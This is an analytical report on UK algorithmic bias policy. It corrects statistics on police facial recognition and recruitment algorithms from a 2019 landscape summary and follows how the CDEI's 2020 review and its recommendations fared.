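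The 95 per cent figure refers to the share of facial recognition matches that were wrong, not the share of people walking past the cameras who were wrongly flagged. It is the average of two police forces' percentages in Big Brother Watch's *“Dangerous and inaccurate” police facial recognition exposed* (2018), which gives 98 per cent for the Met and 91 per cent for South Wales. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that 2,451 of South Wales Police's 2,685 matches were wrong and that the Met wrongly identified 102 people at two Notting Hill Carnivals. Big Brother Watch found that the Met had correctly identified only two people. Counting both forces' matches together gives about 92 per cent.

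Wanted people are rare in a crowd, so even a facial recognition system that seldom errs can produce mostly false alerts. Police spent £320,000 on a trial on London's railways and scanned more than 500,000 faces (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The Russian technology site CNews (2026) reported that the only alert was false, even though that amounts to just one error in half a million scans.

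The early trials still look poor after this correction. An officer needs to know how likely an alert is to be right, and in those trials fewer than one in ten were. But we can infer little from the 95 per cent figure about how well the software told faces apart, and nothing about whether it did so equally well for every ethnic group.

The share of false alerts later fell. Rovatsos and colleagues had already noted a drop to 50 per cent in South Wales. Big Brother Watch's *New report says Government should “urgently stop live facial recognition”* (2023) still put the overall share for the two forces at 89 per cent, but that figure included all the early failures. By October 2025 the Met was scanning more than three million people a year, according to Big Brother Watch (2025). The force counted ten false alerts in that year, eight of them involving black people. Ten cases are too few to compare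 ethnic groups reliably, but the imbalance is a reason to keep recording false alerts.

Rovatsos and colleagues had no British figures on ethnicity, because the Met had considered it unnecessary to record ethnicity, so they relied on research into commercial software. According to the landscape summary, three programs identified people's gender correctly 99 per cent of the time for white men but only 35 per cent for women from ethnic minorities. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the 35 per cent figure should have been checked.

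The figure comes from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), who in *Gender Shades* tested the programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They found these error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ (Megvii) | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
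| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

So 35 per cent was roughly the worst *error* rate for darker-skinned women, and the programs were right about them 65 to 79 per cent of the time. IBM later told Quartz that new software had cut its error rate for this group to about 3.5 per cent.

The corrected figures still show a large disparity, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses gender, while police use software that matches faces. Within months, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology provided better evidence by testing face recognition itself. Statewatch's *Facial recognition fails on race, government study says* reports that the algorithms were far less accurate for African-American and Asian faces than for white ones, and that African-American women were even more likely to be misidentified. Rovatsos and colleagues' concern about police software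 was therefore reasonable, although their most memorable number was wrong.

British tests of facial recognition have given different results for different systems. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live system and found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at the force's usual setting. At less strict settings, black people were more likely to trigger a false alert.

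Results are worse for retrospective facial recognition, in which police compare a picture of a suspect with stored photographs. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory published a test of software for searching the Police National Database. The false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for black people overall, 9.9 per cent for black women, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. Those figures are serious evidence of bias in database searches. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by a company that sells such software, also cites 9.9 per cent for black women, but it is about a Met trial of facial recognition on officers' phones, to which the test's figures may not apply.

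The police inspectorate also found in November 2026 that retrospective facial recognition software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. In a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. This is evidence of automation bias in real police work, whereas Rovatsos and colleagues could illustrate the bias only with an imagined probation officer.

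Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had already challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in court, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used it unlawfully. The judges held that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also breached its equality duty as a public body by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

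The Bridges ruling matters because it made the police responsible for checking whether the software was biased, although the court did not find that it was. Rovatsos and colleagues had predicted that the equality duty would probably require public bodies to consider algorithmic bias, and the ruling confirmed this. It also makes the Met's early decision not to record ethnicity hard to defend. Police have kept using the technology, and in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) the Home Office promised new legislation and an independent watchdog.

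### Recruitment

The medical school that the Commission for Racial Equality condemned in 1988 was St George's in London. Its program imitated the past decisions of human selectors, and its bias kept as many as 60 applicants from getting an interview. Amazon had a similar problem decades later. Its team in Edinburgh trained up to 500 models to recognise some 50,000 terms in CVs, and the models came to favour terms that men used more often. Amazon abandoned the project, though perhaps mainly because it wasn't producing useful results.

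Algorithms may also reduce bias in hiring. Rovatsos and colleagues cite a professional services firm that receives 250,000 applications a year, where the rate at which women passed the first screening rose by 15 per cent after the firm automated it. But a study of three large job sites found that their search tools ranked men's CVs slightly higher than those of similar women, even though the sites did not collect gender. That study is some of the best evidence in the chapter because the researchers measured working systems and controlled for other differences between candidates.

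Discrimination by a particular employer's software remains hard to prove. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. The decision was procedural, and the judge did not find that the software discriminated.

Bias can also affect which jobs people hear about. Rovatsos and colleagues report that Google showed listings for jobs paying more than $200,000 almost six times as often to men as to women, in a study with 17,350 fake users and over 600,000 job listings. The ratio is right, but it was for adverts for a career coaching service that promised help in finding such jobs, not for job listings. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) reports that Google showed these adverts 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to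 the female group.

That experiment used 1,000 simulated users, half listed as male and half as female in Google's settings. Each visited 100 employment websites and then collected adverts from the *Times of India* site. Together they saw about 43,000 adverts of all kinds, so the larger totals in the landscape summary seem to be for the whole study. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment two months later, the coaching adverts appeared only 48 times, all to the male group, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible.

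This weakens the chapter's claim that algorithms show "certain kinds of higher-paid jobs" more often to men, because missing an advert for coaching is not the same as missing a vacancy. Lambrecht and Tucker, whom Rovatsos and colleagues also cite, provide better support for the broader point about job adverts. They found that a Facebook advert for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although it was meant to be gender-neutral. The likely reason is that competition among advertisers makes women more expensive to reach, so an algorithm designed to get the most views for the money will show the advert to more men.

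## What did it recommend, and what did the government's review take from it?

Rovatsos and colleagues end the landscape summary with four recommendations that apply to every sector. They want regulation that lets experts examine systems that are opaque because of commercial secrecy or because the model is too complicated to interpret. They want computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and management researchers to work together, with policies that give them access to data and business practices. They say companies should sign voluntary codes of conduct while lawmakers catch up, although legislation "may ultimately prove necessary". Finally, they want researchers to study the wider problem of "digitally mediated bias", because solutions designed for today's AI techniques will not last.

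These recommendations are very general. They don't name a regulator, a government department or a law that needs to change, or specify who should write the codes of conduct. "Digitally mediated bias" is the vaguest item. The recruitment chapter uses the term for what happens when recruiters treat a system's advice as more objective than its designers intended, which is close to automation bias. The conclusion seems to use it much more broadly, but Rovatsos and colleagues do not define it there or in the glossary.

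They also suggest that most of the worrying systems predict human behaviour. This is a useful observation because it applies to credit scores, reoffending scores and CV filters alike. From there they go on to discuss China's social credit system and forecasts of "the end of money", which was probably little help to officials deciding what to do about existing software. In fairness, their job was to survey the literature. The CDEI was responsible for advising ministers and did so in its final review, which the pandemic delayed until November 2020.

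### Tracing the influence

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation mentions the landscape summary four times in the final review. It puts the summary first in its list of evidence and refers readers to it for more on feedback loops. It says that its work on recruitment and local government began with the summary and a call for evidence, which gave it a broad overview of each sector. The chapters on finance and policing do not mention the summary, and neither do the later chapters on remedies, regulation and transparency, which contain 13 of the 17 recommendations.

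One passage suggests that the final review drew more closely on the landscape summary. Rovatsos and colleagues write that some bias will probably remain whatever anyone does, so people may need to decide "what kinds and degrees of bias are tolerable in certain contexts". The CDEI's final review uses the same eleven words without credit. It omits the end of the sentence, about whether to avoid algorithms altogether in such cases, but raises that possibility elsewhere. A nearby sentence in the review repeats the opening of the CDEI's interim report almost exactly, so the officials who drafted this passage were evidently reusing earlier documents. They may even have been reusing their own words, since the landscape summary thanks the three academics for their "help in writing this report", which implies that other people wrote some of it.

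Other similarities are weaker evidence. Both documents cover the same four sectors, but the CDEI had set these in its terms of reference in May 2019, two months before it published the survey. Work on policing had already begun by then, according to techUK's *CDEI publish interim report on algorithmic bias in decision-making*, while work on local government did not start until the autumn. Both documents also mention Bristol's 35 datasets, Amazon's CV software and job adverts that reached fewer women. The CDEI cites the Data Justice Lab, the BBC and its own review of online targeting for these examples, so it may not have found them in the survey.

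The CDEI also gathered much evidence of its own. It interviewed lenders and recruitment companies. It commissioned the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a security think tank, to study policing, and RUSI interviewed more than 60 people and sent freedom of information requests to every police force in England and Wales. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to policy, ran an online experiment in which people moved money away from banks that used algorithms to decide on loans. They moved twice as much when they learned that the algorithms used social media data or proxies for protected characteristics.

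For the most technical part of the subject, the CDEI relied on another source, the AI company Faculty. Faculty compared the technical methods of reducing bias, and its work informed the CDEI's chapter on remedies. Unlike the landscape summary, that chapter explains the COMPAS dispute correctly.

### Four recommendations and seventeen

The CDEI addressed ten of its recommendations to government and seven to regulators, and gave companies only advice. The recommendations are much more specific than those in the landscape summary, but none has a deadline.

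| Landscape summary | Closest recommendations in the final review |
|---|---|
| Let experts scrutinise opaque systems | Public bodies must publish how they use algorithms (16); regulators should develop tools such as audit standards (14) |
| Collaborate across disciplines, with access to data | The Office for National Statistics should open its secure research service to more organisations (7); government should support data partnerships (8) |
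| Use voluntary codes until legislation | Government should issue guidance on the Equality Act (10) and consider changing the law if that is not enough (11) |
| Study "digitally mediated bias" | None |

The last row needs a qualification, because the CDEI insists throughout that organisations should judge their whole decision-making process, including the people who act on a score. This covers the narrower meaning of "digitally mediated bias", although no recommendation is devoted to it.

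Both documents say that no single rule can define fairness. The CDEI gives the example of a bank that could offer men and women the same chance of a loan, or offer the same chance to men and women who earn the same. It says that doing both is mathematically impossible because men earn more on average. Suppose a bank approves 80 per cent of high earners and 40 per cent of low earners, whatever their sex. If half the men who apply are high earners but only 30 per cent of the women are, it will approve 60 per cent of men and 52 per cent of women. The two aims conflict only because income affects the decision. A bank that ignored income could achieve both, though it would probably lend badly.

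The CDEI is more hopeful than Rovatsos and colleagues about what algorithms might do for fairness. It returns to the 1988 medical school case, in which the program matched the human selectors' decisions 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Even so, the school had a higher proportion of non-European students than most London medical schools. The CDEI argues that the selectors' prejudice probably came to light only because the school had turned it into a program that others could examine. Other schools may have been more prejudiced but left no such evidence.

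#### Data and the law

Several organisations that spoke to the CDEI believed that data protection law prevented them from using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias. The CDEI says this is incorrect, citing the exemption for equality monitoring that Rovatsos and colleagues had also found. It also answers a question they left open, saying that the exemption does not cover decisions about individuals. A lender that used ethnicity to adjust applicants' results would therefore need the applicants' explicit consent or another exception.

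Equality law is less clear. The CDEI warns that using a protected characteristic to reweight a model could be direct discrimination, even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. It thinks resampling the data to make them more representative is probably lawful. Much software from the United States adds to the confusion by applying the American "four-fifths rule", which has no standing in British law. Under this rule, if half of male applicants pass a screening test, at least 40 per cent of female applicants should pass too. The CDEI found many suppliers of recruitment software using it.

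Despite these uncertainties, the CDEI saw no immediate need for a new regulator or primary legislation. It argued that the problems differ by sector and that an algorithm is usually only part of a decision. It also feared that a separate regime would create different standards of discrimination for software and people. The last argument is good because an applicant suffers the same wrong whether a biased manager or a biased program rejects her.

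But existing law does not settle some hard cases. After the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting different prices for men and women, British car insurers turned to facts such as occupation and engine size. Men still paid significantly more. The CDEI said no court had decided when using such facts stops being a fair estimate of risk and becomes indirect discrimination. It therefore asked the government to clarify the Equality Act first and amend it only if necessary. Rovatsos and colleagues also expected legislation to come later, if at all. In the meantime, they looked to voluntary codes, while the CDEI looked to regulators to enforce laws that already bind everyone.

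#### Transparency

The CDEI's firmest proposal was a mandatory duty of transparency for public bodies that use algorithms with a significant influence on decisions that significantly affect people. The duty would cover a tool that sorts people into high, medium and low risk, but not a chatbot that suggests pages on a government website. The public body would have to publish why it chose to use an algorithm, what kind it was, how it fitted into the decision and what had been done to ensure fair treatment. The CDEI also expected it to describe the training data and their known limitations.

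This falls short of what Rovatsos and colleagues wanted. An expert could use such an entry to learn that the system existed and to ask better questions about it, but not to test it. Lenders and private employers would not have to publish anything. The CDEI went further only on policing, where it advised forces to secure access to their suppliers' software and said national regulators should be able to audit the models.

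That matters because the Equality Act works best for people who already have figures. If the figures suggest that an organisation has discriminated, it has to prove that it has not. A rejected applicant rarely has those figures, and under the CDEI's proposals a private company could still keep them to itself.

The final review also did not fill the largest gap that Rovatsos and colleagues had identified, the shortage of evidence about bias in systems already in use. The CDEI found that the extent of the problem in finance was "still relatively unclear". It knew of no evidence that police algorithms in the UK were racially biased, but it also found little evidence about whether those tools worked. None of its 17 recommendations was to commission a study of these questions, although opening up the secure research service would make such studies easier.

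### Was "bias" the wrong question?

One of the review's three independent advisers, who led the Institute for the Future of Work, thought that it did not go far enough. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), published the same day as the review, the adviser supported the findings but criticised the terms of reference for centring on the contested word "bias". The adviser associated that word with individual prejudice and argued that the resulting focus had kept the CDEI from the logical next step, regulation. The article calls for an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require public bodies and companies to assess how their systems affected equality over time and make adjustments where they found harm.

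The adviser's institute had proposed this Act a month earlier, so the conclusion was no surprise. The complaint about individual prejudice is a little unfair, because the CDEI defines bias as an unfair skew in results, whatever its cause, and says it could not separate biased algorithms from biased decisions in general. The adviser had a stronger case in saying that voluntary guidance does not work, and some of the best support for that comes from the CDEI. It found that employers who rejected applicants automatically rarely gave them a way to ask for human review, though official guidance said they should. It also found that organisations usually completed an impact assessment once, at the start or end of a project, and did not update it as the system changed.

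The CDEI says it concentrated on decisions where bias posed a significant and imminent risk, and left aside decisions that were merely arbitrary or unreasonable. This excluded some kinds of unfairness, as became clear during a public row in August 2020, after the CDEI had done its main work. Governments across the UK had cancelled school exams and used a statistical process to adjust teachers' assessments so that grades would resemble those of previous years. A pupil could reasonably object that her grade did not reflect her own work, without showing that the process disadvantaged a protected group. The CDEI added a short case study on the affair to its review. Its chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired the exams regulator in England, and took no part in the late changes to the review.

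Rovatsos and colleagues had made a related criticism of their own survey, acknowledging that attention to algorithms can obscure discrimination in society at large. They and the adviser agree that biased software reflects older inequalities, but this does not settle what to do about it. If the main problem is how police patrol or how employers hire, a law about algorithms could be too narrow, just as a review of them could. The adviser answers that automated systems spread old inequalities at a new scale and speed, so the law has to address them specifically. Which side is right depends partly on how much bias the software adds, which neither document could measure.

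### What happened to the recommendations

The UK government's *Appendix A* (July 2021) reports progress on some of the recommendations. Three regulators (for competition, data protection and communications) had formed a joint forum that would examine algorithms. The Department for Education had asked the CDEI to write guidance for councils on using data in children's social care, which was only part of the local government guidance the CDEI had wanted. A new scheme for buying AI required suppliers to reduce bias and explain their results, but the CDEI had asked for minimum standards in public contracts generally, because public bodies often buy AI as a small part of something else.

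The update does not mention the recommendation on policing, the secure research service or guidance on collecting data about protected characteristics. On transparency, the government promised to pilot some measures later that year but did not commit to making them mandatory.

The pilots led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that the government first published in November 2021. Public bodies use it to describe an algorithmic tool and how it affects decisions, and the government posts the completed records online. It was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers announced that central government departments would have to use it. Few did so quickly, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that there were only 33 records by that January. The requirement is government policy, not law, and it does not bind councils or police forces. Two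 of the four sectors that Rovatsos and colleagues studied are private, and the other two consist largely of bodies that can still choose whether to publish.

Only some of the guidance on equality law that the CDEI wanted has appeared. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had planned to publish advice on AI and the public sector equality duty in September 2021, but published it a year later. The advice helps public bodies meet that duty, which the Bridges ruling had made more pressing. It does not tell banks or private employers which methods of reducing bias are lawful, the uncertainty the CDEI most wanted the government to remove.

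Parliament has since loosened the law on automated decisions. When the CDEI reported, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone entirely by machine only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions more widely, but keeps tight limits on those that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. People still have a right to be told about the decision, to contest it and to ask for a human to intervene. The CDEI had found employers neglecting much the same safeguards, which matter more now that the law permits more automated decisions.

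The CDEI treated facial recognition as outside the core scope of the final review, but the Home Office has since promised legislation on police use of it.

The CDEI had also asked the government to decide who should coordinate this work and track its progress, and offered to do both itself. The government instead closed the centre's independent advisory board in 2023. In February 2024 it renamed the rest of the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
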